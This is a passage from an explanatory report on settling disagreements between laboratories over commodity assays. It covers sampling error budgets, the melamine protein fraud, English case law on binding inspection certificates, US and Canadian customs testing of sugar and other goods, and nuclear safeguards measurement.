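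Esbensen and Vogel both have a professional interest in this. Esbensen advises companies on sampling, wrote a textbook on it, and edits the magazine column in which the paper appeared. Vogel works for an inspection company and in 2023 launched a sampling centre for incinerator ash, which he describes as compliant with the theory. In a shorter version of the paper in *The Elephant in the Room*, they suggest that contracts cite the standard DS 3077. Esbensen chaired the group that wrote that standard.

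Esbensen and Vogel also probably exaggerate how much traders neglect sampling. Holmes (2022), in *The ongoing challenge of representative sampling of bulk mineral commodities*, writes that sampling for international trade generally follows national or ISO standards. The referee in the Louis Dreyfus contract can also rule on sampling equipment. In the shorter version, Esbensen and Vogel add that some sellers ask for accredited sampling or send a supervisor. In another note there, they revise their earlier claim that the umpire's fee deters manipulation, putting the fee at $1,000 to $2,000 per element, far less than a party could gain by adjusting its result slightly.

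The proposed sentence would give a seller grounds to object to a bad cutter. It would not show whether the cutter was biased, and the random part of *P* would remain even if everyone complied. Compliance may also be expensive or impossible at some sites. ISO prefers sampling from a moving stream and warns that its methods for stationary lots only minimize some of the systematic errors, so a smelter that receives concentrate by truck might have to install a conveyor and cutter.

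Bruce and Minnitt accept that near-perfect sampling is not always feasible and see value in cheaper compromises for controlling a plant. But for goods on sale they want the theory followed strictly, and they warn that following an ISO standard does not guarantee a correct sample. Bruce works for FLSmidth, which supplies mining equipment.

### Gaylard's platinum shipment

Gaylard's talk, published by LBMA (2017), uses the $550,000 platinum shipment to put a value on the errors that an assay exchange leaves out. The shipment is a small producer's daily load of 90 tonnes, carried in three trucks. It contains 620 ounces of platinum and related metals, including some gold. The smelter weighs and samples the load, and both sides assay the same sample.

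Gaylard takes the sum of the splitting limits, which range from 6% to 12% depending on the metal, as the analytical risk. This comes to $35,282, or 6.4% of the shipment's value. For weighing, moisture and sampling errors, he uses typical figures based on long experience in the industry. Because the errors are independent, he combines them by adding their squares.

| Source of error | Precision | Ounces | Ounces squared |
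|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | ±0.5% | 3.1 | 10 |
| Moisture | ±1% | 6.2 | 38 |
| Sampling and preparation | ±5% | 31.0 | 961 |
| Analysis | ±6.4% | 39.7 | 1,574 |
| Total | ±8.2% | 50.8 | 2,583 |

The square root of 2,583 is 50.8 ounces, which is 8.2% of the metal and raises the risk to about $45,000. Repeating the calculation for each metal gives almost the same sum, $45,197. Nearly all of the increase comes from sampling. Gaylard concludes that the parties should work first on their analysis, the largest item, although better sampling would also reduce the risk significantly.

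That ranking depends on treating the splitting limits as estimates of precision, although traders often set them by habit or negotiation. Gaylard says these limits were in line with the industry's performance. But even a limit that exactly matches the laboratories' precision overstates the error in the settlement.

The average of two independent results has half the standard deviation of their difference. So if the laboratories are unbiased and 95% of the gaps between their results fall within a limit *L*, 95% of the averages fall within *L*/2 of the sample's true content. The analytical figure in the table should then be ±3.2%, or about $17,600. If the ±5% for sampling is also a 95% range, the total becomes ±6.0%, or about $33,000.

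On these assumptions, the total risk is smaller than Gaylard's, but sampling accounts for more than two-thirds of the variance. Including the omitted errors nearly doubles the risk, compared with a 28% rise in Gaylard's calculation. The parties would do better to spend their money on the sampler first. Both calculations use typical figures rather than repeated samples from an actual shipment.

### When every laboratory uses the same flawed test

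Even with a perfect sample, the settlement will be wrong if all three laboratories use a test with the same fault. This error persisted in the Cornish copper trade for years because the assayers all used a method that failed to recover some of the copper. A fraud in the protein trade did much more harm than the copper error.

Laboratories commonly measure protein by the Kjeldahl or Dumas test. Both measure nitrogen and multiply it by a conversion factor, assuming that the nitrogen comes from protein. Griffiths describes how suppliers exploited this in 2007 by adding melamine, an industrial chemical, to Chinese wheat gluten for pet food. *Melamine analysis at the forefront* (Watkins, 2009) reports that melamine is 66% nitrogen and links it to the deaths of thousands of pets in 2007 and at least six babies in China in 2008.

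Feed laboratories usually estimate protein by multiplying nitrogen by 6.25, so one kilogram of melamine in 100 kg of gluten raises the protein result by about four percentage points without adding any protein. Two laboratories could agree well within Gafta's limit of 0.50% and both be too high by about eight times that limit, and an umpire who also measured nitrogen would confirm their figure.

Chemists had to test for the melamine itself. Under the method in FDA's *Laboratory Information Bulletin LIB 4423 Melamine and Related Compounds*, they accept a negative result only after adding a known trace of melamine to a sample and confirming that the test detects it. Near-infrared light can also be used to measure protein. Scientific American reports that inspectors use it to screen more than 90% of the world's wheat, though some doubt that it could replace the nitrogen tests economically.

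This kind of error is harder to find when a trade contract specifies one method for all three laboratories. Occasionally checking a lot by an unrelated method would cost little compared with testing every lot twice.

### Do the errors even out?

The traders are largely right that gains and losses from random sampling errors cancel over many lots. The table uses the shared error of 0.058 points from ISO's example. It compares the error's typical effect on the total payment when it varies at random with the effect of a constant bias of the same size.

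| Lots of 500 tonnes | Random error | Constant bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| 20 (one cargo) | $15,500 | $70,000 |
| 240 (twelve cargoes) | $54,000 | $834,000 |

The total random error grows with the square root of the number of lots, so it shrinks as a share of the trade, while the bias grows in proportion to the trade. Random errors even out only over many lots between the same two firms. A buyer who overpays for a single cargo gets nothing back when the mine undercharges someone else.

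Esbensen argues that a sampling bias changes each time someone tries to measure it, so nobody can subtract it the way a laboratory subtracts a known error. A changing bias would even out only if it favoured each side equally. A cutter that loses rich, coarse particles may lose more on some days than on others, but it costs the seller money nearly every day.

The parties can look for bias by stopping the conveyor and removing everything from a short section of the belt. ISO treats these stopped-belt samples as the reference for checking other methods. ISO's *Iron ores experimental methods for checking the bias of sampling* advises that if one party suspects a large bias under particular conditions, most of the testing should be done under those conditions. With the errors in the copper example, the parties would need to compare the two methods on nearly thirty lots to have an 80% chance of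 detecting a bias of 0.058 points.

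## When can a party challenge the umpire's result?

Under English law, which governs many commodity contracts, a party that challenges the umpire's result only because it thinks the figure is wrong will usually fail. It has a better chance if the laboratory used a method other than the agreed one, even if the figure is right. English judges reason that the buyer and seller agreed to accept the result of a particular test, including the tester's mistakes, and not the result of a different test.

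### Experts, arbitrators and an older kind of umpire

An arbitrator decides a dispute after hearing both sides, while an expert uses professional knowledge to determine a fact, such as a fair rent or the value of some shares. Lord Esher said in *Re Dawdy* (1885) that an arbitrator must hear the parties and any evidence they wish to give, but a valuer may decide "solely by the use of his eyes, his knowledge and his skill". Jones, in *Expert Determination in Commercial Contracts*, adds that an arbitrator has to choose among the parties' arguments and usually gives reasons, while an expert often does neither. The English courts supervise arbitrators under the Arbitration Act 1996, whereas an expert's authority comes only from the contract.

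An umpire laboratory normally counts as an expert. It tests a sealed sample and reports a number, without hearing from either party or explaining why one of them was wrong. Under most of the formulas described earlier, the parties combine its result with their own to get the settlement assay, so the laboratory does not choose that figure itself. Calling the laboratory an umpire makes no difference, because judges look at what the contract requires it to do.

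In commodity arbitration, "umpire" meant someone who judged arguments, not a chemist testing a sealed packet of concentrate. As i-law's *Umpires* explains, each party used to appoint its own arbitrator, and if the two disagreed, they appointed an umpire and withdrew. The umpire then decided the dispute alone, and the former arbitrators could argue for the sides that had appointed them. The Arbitration Act 1950 made this the default when two arbitrators failed to agree. Since the 1996 Act, the default has been a third arbitrator who chairs the panel, with an umpire only if the parties choose to have one.

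Courts elsewhere have not always treated an expert's decision as final. In 1997 a judge in Western Australia struck down a clause that made an expert's decision "final and binding", on the ground that it stopped the parties from going to court. Jones finds the ruling hard to reconcile with other cases and doubts that many judges will follow it.

### Why a mistaken certificate can stand

Grain Disputes' practitioner article *Quality Final at Loading. Final Means Final. Almost* describes the leading English case, which concerned 5,000 tonnes of durum wheat. The contract was for No. 3 Hard Amber Durum Wheat and made the inspector's certificate at loading final, as Gafta's rules also allow. The inspector certified that grade, but a second examination at discharge found that the wheat was only No. 3 Amber Durum, with too few glassy kernels to count as hard. The inspector admitted the mistake,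 but the Court of Appeal held the German buyer to the certificate, and the buyer recovered nothing.

In *Toepfer v Continental Grain Co* (1974), Lord Justice Cairns reasoned that parties agree to a binding certificate to avoid disputes about quality, and that they would not avoid them if either side could easily "go behind a valid certificate". He allowed exceptions for fraud and for a fundamental mistake by the certifier. According to the law firm HFW's *Soft commodities* (2020), the certificate binds the buyer even if the inspector was negligent.

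More money was at stake in *Septo Trading Inc. v Tintrade Ltd*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2021. Septo bought 41,335 tonnes of fuel oil loaded at Ventspils, Latvia. The contract allowed at most 0.1% sediment, based on a test that estimates how much would form in long-term storage. The inspection company SGS combined samples from the shore tanks and certified 0.04%. After the oil reached Gibraltar, another inspector found 0.37%.

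The trial judge found that the cargo failed the specification because the oils from the seven shore tanks were incompatible when blended, and that SGS's samples did not represent the cargo loaded. He awarded Septo $3,058,801, but the Court of Appeal reversed the award because the parties' email confirming the deal made the inspector's result binding except in cases of fraud or manifest error. Besides misleading every laboratory that tests it, an unrepresentative sample can therefore produce a result that binds both parties. Better evidence cannot displace a binding certificate, which makes it stronger than a presumption such as the one that customs tests are correct.

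Lord Justice Males pointed out that no two sets of samples from a liquid cargo are likely to be identical. Without a binding certificate, a seller could pass the test at loading and still face a claim based on a different sample taken weeks later in another country. In his view, the seller's obligation was to deliver oil that the inspector certified as meeting the specification, so Septo received what the contract promised even though the oil did not meet the specification.

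The parties could have chosen a weaker certificate, such as the one in BP's standard terms, which is binding "for invoicing purposes" but leaves the buyer free to claim damages later. Their email adopted those terms wherever they did not conflict with it. The trial judge thought the two provisions could work together. The appeal judges thought BP's version would leave the word "binding" in the email with no practical effect, so they applied the email alone. Males accepted that traders may reasonably prefer a certificate that is only evidence, but thought it would be strange to provide for one by first calling it binding.

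### An accurate test that did not bind

In *Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc* (2001), the inspector used a better test than the one in the contract, and the seller could no longer rely on the certificate. Petrotrade had sold Veba 25,000 tonnes of gasoil, a fuel similar to diesel, for loading at Antwerp. The contract set a maximum density of 0.876 kilograms a litre and named a test method, ASTM D1298. The inspector used D4052 instead and measured 0.8750.

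The buyer later claimed that the gasoil was too dense. According to Steamship Mutual's *Cargo Quality* (2002), the two sides agreed that D4052 was more modern and more accurate, that inspectors in Antwerp customarily used it, and that the samples would also have passed under D1298. The seller argued that the change of method was therefore immaterial and asked the court to dismiss the claim without a trial. The first judge refused, and the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal.

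Lord Justice Simon Brown's reasoning appears in the High Court's *AIC Ltd v Its Testing Services (UK) Ltd* (2005), a later case about another wrong test. Under older law, a party could overturn an expert's figure by showing that a mistake had affected it. Judges had since abandoned that rule, so the parties are bound even if the expert carries out the instructions badly. They are not bound if the expert departs from the instructions, because they never agreed to accept a result produced that way, even if the correct procedure would have given the same answer. Simon Brown excused only trivial departures, where it is obvious that the change "could make no possible difference to either party". Lord Justice Dyson would have asked whether the parties would reasonably have regarded the departure as enough to invalidate the result.

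Bingham, writing in the magazine Building, thought that almost anyone in commerce would laugh at the idea that a better test was void because the contract named a worse one. The objection is a serious one, because the rule gives a party that dislikes a result a reason to search the laboratory's paperwork for a slip. But Bingham also explains that judges prefer the rule because they can see fairly easily whether an inspector followed instructions, and can seldom say with confidence what would have happened if the inspector had followed them. The gasoil passed by only 0.001, close enough to the limit that the choice of method could decide the result.

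The ruling allowed Veba, the buyer, to try to prove that the gasoil was too dense, which a binding certificate would have prevented. It did not award any damages.

The distinction would matter in an ordinary assay dispute. The Louis Dreyfus copper contract requires the umpire to correct its gold and silver results for metal lost in the slag and the cupel. If English law applied and the umpire miscalculated the correction, the parties would probably have to accept the result. If the umpire left the correction out, either party could probably reject the result, even if the omission cost it less than a miscalculation would have.

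### A claim against the laboratory

The later case shows how hard it can be for a buyer to use this right in time. In 1996 AIC, a trading firm with little experience of gasoline, bought a cargo from Mobil and resold it to Galaxy. The specification limited vapour pressure to 9.0 pounds per square inch, measured by method D5191. The inspection company, ITS, used D323 by mistake and certified 8.22. Tests in New York by the correct method gave results between 9.04 and 9.69, and Galaxy refused the regular gasoline.

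ITS, which had charged £1,601.24 for the inspection, retested what remained of its samples by the correct method and got an average above the limit. It did not tell AIC. When AIC telephoned the next day, an ITS manager said ITS would stand by its certificate, and AIC's bank paid Mobil the day after that. A Swiss court eventually ordered AIC to pay Galaxy about $1.17 million, plus interest and costs.

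AIC sued ITS, which argued that its task had ended when it issued the certificate, as an arbitrator's does after an award. Mr Justice Cresswell rejected the comparison. He held that ITS had a duty to take reasonable care over the certificate, to review the work if something cast doubt on it, and to send both parties a correction if one was needed. He also found that ITS had been dishonest. The Court of Appeal disagreed in part, ruling in *AIC Ltd v ITS Testing Services (UK) Ltd (‘the Kriti Palm’)* (2006) that AIC could establish deliberate concealment but not deceit.

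A buyer may therefore have a claim against a careless laboratory even when it has none against the seller. This makes finality less harsh, although the buyer must prove that the laboratory was negligent, not just that its result was wrong.

### Fraud, obvious blunders and the wrong goods

Fraud is the clearest ground for setting a certificate aside. Grain Disputes notes that if the inspector cheated, it does not matter whether the cheating changed the outcome.

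According to HFW, a party can challenge a result for manifest error only if the contract provides for it. Manifest error means, roughly, a mistake so obvious that nobody could reasonably dispute it. If an umpire reported 2.91% copper in a concentrate that both parties had put at about 29%, the misplaced decimal point would probably qualify. A report of 29.6% when the true figure was 29.3% probably would not, even if months of further testing proved it wrong. In the gasoil case, the first judge called the use of the wrong test a manifest error. The appeal judges relied instead on the departure from instructions, which is a ground for challenge even if the contract has no exception for manifest error.

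A certificate is also final only on the matters it covers. In *The Bow Cedar* (1980), which HFW describes, buyers of Brazilian crude groundnut oil received groundnut oil mixed with soya bean oil. The certificate was final on qualities such as moisture and impurities, but not on whether the oil was groundnut oil, so the buyers won. The durum wheat buyer could not use this argument because "hard" was part of the grade that the inspector had to certify. Buyers of the wheat gluten that contained melamine might have had a better case, because a certificate could be final on protein content without deciding whether the product was wheat gluten.

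### Agreeing on the method, the sample and the question

The gasoil contract named D1298 but also required the inspector to work in the manner customary at the port. The judges held that custom applied only where the contract did not name a method. The parties could have prevented the dispute by naming the better test, or by allowing any method of equal or greater accuracy. The second option is less certain because they might later argue about which methods qualify.

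In a dispute over 375 tonnes of Australian lentils, the parties changed the sample halfway through. Three arbitrators decided the case in September 2025, in Grain Trade Australia's *GTA Arbitration No. 398*. Under the contract, a certificate based on samples taken during packing was final. The ITS group's inspector attended the packing of only eight of the fifteen containers. The group's laboratory failed the lentils twice, and the seller objected that the sample did not represent the whole shipment.

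The buyer and seller then agreed to use new samples from the port of destination, which ITS would test in Australia. The seller also wanted its own representatives to watch the unloading and a second laboratory, Amspec, to test the samples at the same time. The buyer never agreed to this. ITS failed nine of the fifteen containers. Amspec later tested samples from all the containers and a composite sample, and failed only four containers.

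The arbitrators held that the parties had replaced the packing samples with the destination samples, and that the seller had broken the contract. They found no sign of an agreement to be bound by Amspec's results. They explained their reasoning on the evidence only briefly, and cited the failed packing tests in support even though both parties had conceded that those samples were unreliable. The new agreement apparently had no rule for combining fifteen results or for resolving a disagreement between two laboratories.

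The award also did not settle how much the buyer owed. The buyer had withheld about A$134,000 of the A$388,000 price, mostly for a discount of US$200 a tonne, while the seller put the usual discount at US$30 to US$40. Neither side had proved its figure, and the arbitrators, unlike ITS, could not find the answer by measuring, so they asked for more evidence.

An expert can also use the right method but answer the wrong question. In *Begum v Hossain & Anor* (Court of Appeal, 2015), two owners of a restaurant settled a dispute by agreeing that one would buy the other's shares at a price set by a valuer. The settlement gave the valuer access to the company's records, including handwritten notes of its takings. An accountant's report for the seller concluded from these notes that the official accounts seriously understated sales. The valuer used only the official accounts, believing it was not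 a valuer's job to decide whether they were truthful.

The judges set the valuation aside because the settlement did not allow the valuer to ignore the notes. He could have read them and given them little weight, and nobody could have challenged that judgment. By the same reasoning, if an umpire were told to assay three portions and report the average but tested only two, its result would probably not bind the parties, even if it did the tests well.

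## What happens when one of the parties is a government?

When a customs authority and an importer get different results, the government's figure normally prevails. A buyer and seller can agree on an umpire because each needs the other's consent to trade, but a customs authority does not need the importer's consent. It tests the goods in its own laboratory, charges duty based on the result, and makes the first decision on any objection. United States customs law still gives private results some weight, though how much depends on the goods.

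### Crude oil, ores and wool

The rule for crude oil looks most like a splitting limit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of commercial laboratory tests in liquidation* (1990), Customs accepts a result from a commercial laboratory it has accredited if the result is within 0.11 percent of its own. If the gap is wider, Customs uses its own result unless the laboratory can show Customs is wrong. The rule specifies a test for water and sediment, which are not oil and so reduce the quantity subject to duty.

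Customs uses the commercial laboratory's result if it differs from its own by no more than the limit. Otherwise it uses its own result, without averaging the two or sending a sample to an umpire. Suppose Customs finds 0.40% water and sediment and the commercial laboratory finds 0.51%. If the limit is in percentage points, the importer is credited with the full 0.51%, where a splitting limit would give it 0.455%. If the laboratory finds 0.52%, the figure drops back to 0.40%, which adds 1,100 barrels of dutiable oil to a million-barrel cargo compared with the 0.51% result. An importer that overstated the water and sediment would therefore keep the whole gain, not half, as long as it stayed within the limit. The main protection is probably that a laboratory caught doing this could lose its accreditation.

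For ores, Customs can use the settlement assay that the buyer and seller have agreed on. Its laboratory tests its own samples and may obtain a certified copy of the commercial results for moisture and metal content. If the two disagree substantially, the laboratory's director reviews the Customs tests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Testing by Customs laboratory* (1973), Customs then uses its own results unless the director finds both that the gap is no larger than one would expect between qualified laboratories and that the settlement result would not lead to a different tariff classification or rate of duty.

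The first condition works like a reproducibility limit but gives no number. The government can rely fairly safely on a settlement assay, because a seller that agreed to a low figure to save the buyer duty would lose money on the sale. The second condition deals with thresholds. For example, an ore might be charged a higher rate of duty once it contains 10% lead. If the settlement assay is 10.3% and Customs finds 10.5%, the director can accept the settlement assay. If the figures are 9.9% and 10.1%, the gap is the same, but the Customs figure applies and the importer pays the higher rate. Customs therefore accepts private results only where little depends on them. A threshold in an AI rule would raise the same problem.

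When duty on wool is based on weight, Customs uses the clean yield, roughly the usable fibre left after cleaning. Customs tests a sample and mails the result to the importer, who has 14 days to request a second test under *Laboratory testing for clean yield* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Customs must agree if the request appears to be in good faith and there is still suitable wool to test.

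An importer can prepare for this by asking Customs to take two samples from the bales at the start and hold one back, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Wool and Hair* (1973) allows. Because the second sample also comes directly from the bales, it could reveal a sampling error that a portion of the first sample would not. If Customs has no second sample, it reweighs and resamples the bales at the importer's expense, and the importer may watch.

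An importer who is still dissatisfied has another 14 days to ask for a commercial test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Importer's request for commercial laboratory test* (1973), a Customs director has the wool selected, approves the place of testing and supervises the work. The importer pays for the test, including the Customs officers' travel costs. The government can order a further test at its own expense if it is dissatisfied with any of the results.

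The Code of Federal Regulations' *Final determination of clean yield* (1973) requires the director to consider all the tests but gives no formula for combining the results. If three tests of 100 tonnes of wool gave yields of 61%, 58% and 57%, the mean would be 58.7%, the median 58% and the mean of the closest pair 57.5%. The director could choose any of these, and perhaps the 61%. The importer can get something close to an umpire's analysis but does not know in advance how much weight the director will give it.

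### Seventeen samples of Brazilian sugar

In late 2007, American Sugar Refining imported 36.6 million pounds (about 16,600 tonnes) of sugar from Brazil. It declared the cargo as raw sugar under an import quota with a much lower duty. The tariff defined raw sugar as sugar whose sucrose content, in the dry state, corresponded to a polarization below 99.5 degrees. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Protest and Application for Further Review No 4601-09-101488; Classification of Sugar* (2010), the agency's New York laboratory tested seventeen samples and found an average of 99.679 degrees, with a margin of error of 0.13 degrees.

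Customs had at first accepted the declaration but reclassified the sugar in January 2009. The new rate was 35.74 cents a kilogram, or about $5.9 million on the whole cargo. American Sugar objected and produced results from four other laboratories, all below 99.5. The ruling calls the three American laboratories independent, although one of them belonged to American Sugar. The table shows the four results and what would have happened if Customs had averaged each with its own result.

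| Laboratory | Result (degrees) | Gap from Customs | Average with Customs | Raw sugar on that average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stillwell & Gladding | 99.3188 | 0.3602 | 99.4989 | Yes |
| American Sugar's own | 99.4324 | 0.2466 | 99.5557 | No |
| New York Sugar Trade Laboratory | 99.3271 | 0.3519 | 99.5031 | No |
| Brazilian laboratory, before shipment | 99.2006 | 0.4784 | 99.4398 | Yes |

American Sugar argued that four consistent results were enough to cast doubt on the fifth. It also pointed to delays. Customs sent the samples to New York on December 6, and the laboratory received them twenty days later and took another month to report.

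Customs rejected the protest in November 2010. By statute, courts presume that a Customs decision is correct, and case law extends this presumption to the agency's testing methods and results. An importer can rebut the presumption with a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence to succeed if unanswered. The government must then produce its own evidence. Customs held that conflicting results alone do not make a *prima facie* case. The Customs laboratory had used a recognised international method with a known error rate and was accredited to ISO/IEC 17025. The other laboratories swore that they used the same method, but none was accredited by Customs or an independent body.

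American Sugar also cited an earlier decision in which Customs had set aside a result from its own laboratory. Customs replied that that case involved a conflict between two Customs laboratories. An importer's best evidence may therefore be a second government test, which the importer cannot arrange. There appears to be no later court decision on the shipment.

Customs had a reasonable argument for preferring its own laboratory. It has to classify every importer's sugar consistently, and it often cannot confirm that an outside laboratory tested the same goods. If private results could easily override its own, importers could choose laboratories that tend to report low results. But accreditation is evidence of general competence, and the ruling did not explain why four laboratories had all found less sucrose than Customs.

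### The cargo under trade rules

Simple averaging would have made the classification depend on which private laboratory's result was averaged with that of Customs. The average with Stillwell & Gladding's result is 0.0011 degrees below the threshold. The New York Sugar Trade Laboratory's result was only 0.0083 degrees higher than Stillwell & Gladding's, but using it puts the average above the threshold.

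Sugar traders would not have averaged any of these pairs, because every gap exceeds the 0.15-degree limit in the ICE contract. If Customs and American Sugar's own laboratory had been the two parties and one of the other three the umpire, the closest-pair rule would have given between 99.32 and 99.38 degrees, depending on the umpire, and the middle-of-three rule would have given 99.4324. The umpire's figure alone would also have been below 99.5, so American Sugar would have won under every trade formula.

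It would have lost with a slightly wider limit. The results from Customs and American Sugar's laboratory differed by 0.2466 degrees, so with a limit of 0.25 they would have averaged their results to 99.5557 and not called an umpire.

Random error does not explain the gaps well. If Customs' margin of 0.13 is a 95% range and the other laboratories were equally precise, two unbiased results should differ by more than 0.18 degrees only one time in twenty. All four gaps are larger. At least one laboratory was probably biased, or the laboratories were measuring slightly different things.

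Water could account for much of the difference. The tariff refers to sugar in the dry state, and Customs reported a "corrected" polarization, but the ruling does not specify the correction or whether the other laboratories made it. If the other laboratories tested the sugar as delivered and it contained 0.2% water, converting their figures to a dry basis would raise all three American results above 99.5. An umpire following the trade's practice would then have accurately measured the sugar as delivered, when the tariff required a figure for dry sugar. If the other laboratories had already corrected for water, their agreement would be much stronger evidence against Customs.

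### How an importer can overturn a government test

The presumption is easier to defeat when the government uses a new test. In 1994 the importer Libas brought in 32 bales of cotton fabric that the Indian government had certified as hand-loomed. The Customs laboratory in Los Angeles applied a test it had invented and concluded that power looms had made the fabric. A trial court accepted this finding, but the Federal Circuit overturned it on appeal in *Libas, Ltd. v. United States* (1999) because nobody had shown that the test was reliable.

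Judges assess a method's reliability by asking whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs and how widely experts accept it. The trial court reconsidered the loom test and found it unreliable, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Slip Op. 02-45* (2002). The standard sugar test easily meets these criteria, so they did little to help American Sugar.

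They also don't help when the two sides accept the method but disagree about how someone carried it out. In the U.S. Court of International Trade's *American Sporting Goods v. United States* (2003), the importer and Customs both accepted a procedure for measuring the outer surface of a shoe's upper but disputed whether their testers had followed it. To prove such a mistake, an importer usually needs the laboratory's records or something left to retest.

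U.S. Customs and Border Protection measured Savannah Foods' Mexican raw sugar at 99.268 degrees of polarity, but an outside laboratory found 98.678. Customs' quality procedures called for a new analysis when an importer protested, but its laboratory had disposed of the samples. The laboratory checked its calculations and offered to test other genuine samples, but there were none. Customs denied the protest in *Protest 1703-99-100202; polarity degrees for raw sugars* (2000), partly because no direct evidence showed that its tests were inaccurate. The missing samples were the most likely source of such evidence. In a private sale, there would normally have been a sealed reserve portion to retest.

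Savannah's loss was small because both results were below 99.5 degrees and its duty rose by only 0.4 cents a kilogram for each degree. The gap of 0.59 degrees cost it about $2.36 a tonne. American Sugar's gaps were smaller but spanned the threshold, and they cost it more than $300 a tonne.

### A century of disputes over the polariscope

American importers had been disputing sugar tests since the 1890s. Under the Tariff Act of 1897, they paid 0.95 cents a pound on sugar that tested up to 75 degrees on a polariscope, an instrument that measures polarization, plus 0.035 cents for each further degree. Sugar traders had used the instrument for about twenty years. The buyer and seller each had a chemist read the scale by eye, and if the readings differed, they settled on the average or a third test.

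The Treasury, which ran Customs, now corrected the readings for temperature. Its testers added 0.3 degrees for every 10°C above 17.5°C, the temperature at which the makers calibrated the polariscope. On ten million pounds of sugar tested at 27.5°C, the correction would have raised the duty by $1,050, or about 0.6% for sugar of 96 degrees. Importers sued, arguing that "testing by the polariscope" meant testing as traders did it.

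They won at first. In 1903 Judge Townsend accepted that the corrected figures were generally more accurate, but held that Congress had used a phrase with a settled commercial meaning, which the Treasury could not change. He was also troubled that the correction could make refined sugar appear more than 100% pure. A government tester, Ernest Chapman, testified that about 30% of the foreign sugars he had tested under the new rules came out at 100 or over. He entered those above 100 as exactly 100, explaining, "I didn't think it would look well to report them." Townsend wondered why the government did not just test the sugar at 17.5°C.

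The appeal judges reversed the decision the next year. Lacombe (1904), in *United States v. Bartram Bros*, reasoned that Congress must have wanted a scientific measurement, because the polariscope was a scientific instrument used by chemists, not traders. If someone invented a perfect method, the government should not have to keep using the old one. The Treasury could choose the method as long as it acted in good faith and did not make the test less accurate than it was when Congress adopted it.

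Under this reasoning, the government can improve its official method without the importer's consent. In the English gasoil case, a more accurate test did not bind the buyer because the contract named a different one. The two approaches are consistent because the gasoil parties had chosen their method, while Congress had left the choice to the Treasury. But an importer cannot protect itself by negotiating over the method, as a party to a sales contract can.

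Lacombe also noted that the government had never adopted the trade's way of resolving disagreements. Under its first rules for the sugar test, in 1883, the government averaged two or more results, but its own chemists produced all of them.

*United States v. Lueder* (1907), a Second Circuit case, concerned the duty on 220 packages of molasses that had oozed from sugar bags on a ship. The duty was three cents a gallon if the molasses tested below 56 degrees and six cents if it tested above. The government had tested two cans of samples, each divided between two experts. They read 55.9 and 56.0 degrees for the first can and 56.1 twice for the second, for an average of 56.025. Under the rules, the average stood because the cans agreed within half a degree. This worked like a splitting limit, except that the government supplied both results.

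Private chemists had found much less sugar. The Second Circuit case report gives one result of 54.7 degrees, from two days after the official test, and another of 53.0, from five days after that. Either the middle-of-three rule or the closest-pair rule, applied to these two results and the official 56.025, would have put the molasses below 56 degrees and halved the duty. One of the private chemists said he would probably have read 0.3 or 0.4 degrees higher if he had followed the government's procedure.

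The molasses was also fermenting, which raises the reading at first and can later lower it. A government retest in March gave 56.85, and one in November gave 52.7. A majority of the customs appraisers who first heard the case sided with the importer, partly because of the private results. The judges reversed that decision. They preferred the official test because it was closest to the date of import and its procedure was uniform, even if not always accurate. The importer argued that an excess of 0.025 degrees was too trivial to count, but the statute referred to fractions of a degree.

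A last attempt to overturn the temperature correction reached the Supreme Court in 1908. The importer argued that the Treasury had taken over Congress's power to set duties. Chief Justice Fuller found no real constitutional question, only a dispute about what the statute meant, which the lower courts had already decided. The Court dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the correction.

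In all these disputes, from the molasses to the Brazilian cargo, the government's readings were higher than the private ones. But importers have no reason to protest when Customs reports a lower figure than theirs, so these cases are not good evidence that government laboratories generally report higher figures than private ones.

### When a government accepts the trade's figure

The Treasury did use the traders' results when both sides agreed. In one group of shipments, American Sugar Refining, again the importer, accepted duty based on the average of the buyer's and seller's tests, and the Treasury authorised this by a special order. The company later complained that officials should have followed the regulations, although it had spent years arguing that only commercial tests were lawful. Platt (1909), in *American Sugar Refining Co. v. United States*, upheld the duty, noting that by then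 nobody could recover the facts needed for another measurement.

Canada made this the starting point of its raw sugar policy. Under the Canada Customs and Revenue Agency's *Tariff Classification, Sampling, and Testing of Raw Sugar* (2002), officials classified sugar by its "settlement polarization", normally the average of the buyer's and seller's results. If those differed by 0.25 degrees, a third party tested the sugar and the closest-pair rule applied. The agency received a 200-gram portion of the same sample and kept part of it until the appeal period ended. Keeping a reserve like this could have given Savannah Foods its retest.

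The agency could still test its own portion, and if the results conflicted, its laboratory's figure decided the classification. The policy therefore relieved the government of routine testing but did not give importers a neutral umpire. In 2026 Canada's border agency proposed to repeal the policy document because it was out of date and few people used it, according to GHY's *CBSA to Repeal Memorandum D10-2-3* (2026).

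In the Canadian International Trade Tribunal's *Appeal No. AP-2000-052* (2002), a company that made nutrition bars tried to challenge the Canadian laboratory without a test of its own. The government had charged it anti-dumping duties for refined sugar on cane sugar crystals it imported from the United States. The government's laboratory found 99.7 degrees. The sugar manufacturer's specification gave a sucrose content of 99.0% to 99.5%, but the importer could not say how anyone had measured it. A government chemist acknowledged that the laboratory's test could be wrong by as much as 0.2 degrees. Even if the result was too high by that amount, the true figure would have been 99.5 degrees, which was still just too high for raw sugar, and the tribunal accepted the government's result.

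### Inspectors and nuclear material

In nuclear safeguards, a government is the party under inspection. States declare how much uranium and plutonium their civil facilities hold, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declarations with their own measurements. The inspectors want to know whether anyone has diverted material that could go into a weapon, and a compromise figure doesn't help them find out. If an operator declares 2.00 kg of plutonium in a can and an inspector measures 1.90 kg, averaging the two would ignore half of the 0.10 kg that may have been diverted.

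Inspectors instead ask whether measurement error could explain the difference. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) helps them judge this by listing how precise each method should be under normal working conditions. It separates random error from systematic error, which is roughly bias. The table gives some of the values as standard deviations, in percent of the amount measured.

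| Measurement | Random | Systematic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing an item of up to 20 kg on an electronic balance | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Plutonium in a can of oxide, by counting neutrons | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Uranium in a fresh low-enriched fuel assembly, by counting neutrons | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Plutonium in a waste drum, by counting neutrons | 10.0 | 5.0 | 11.2 |

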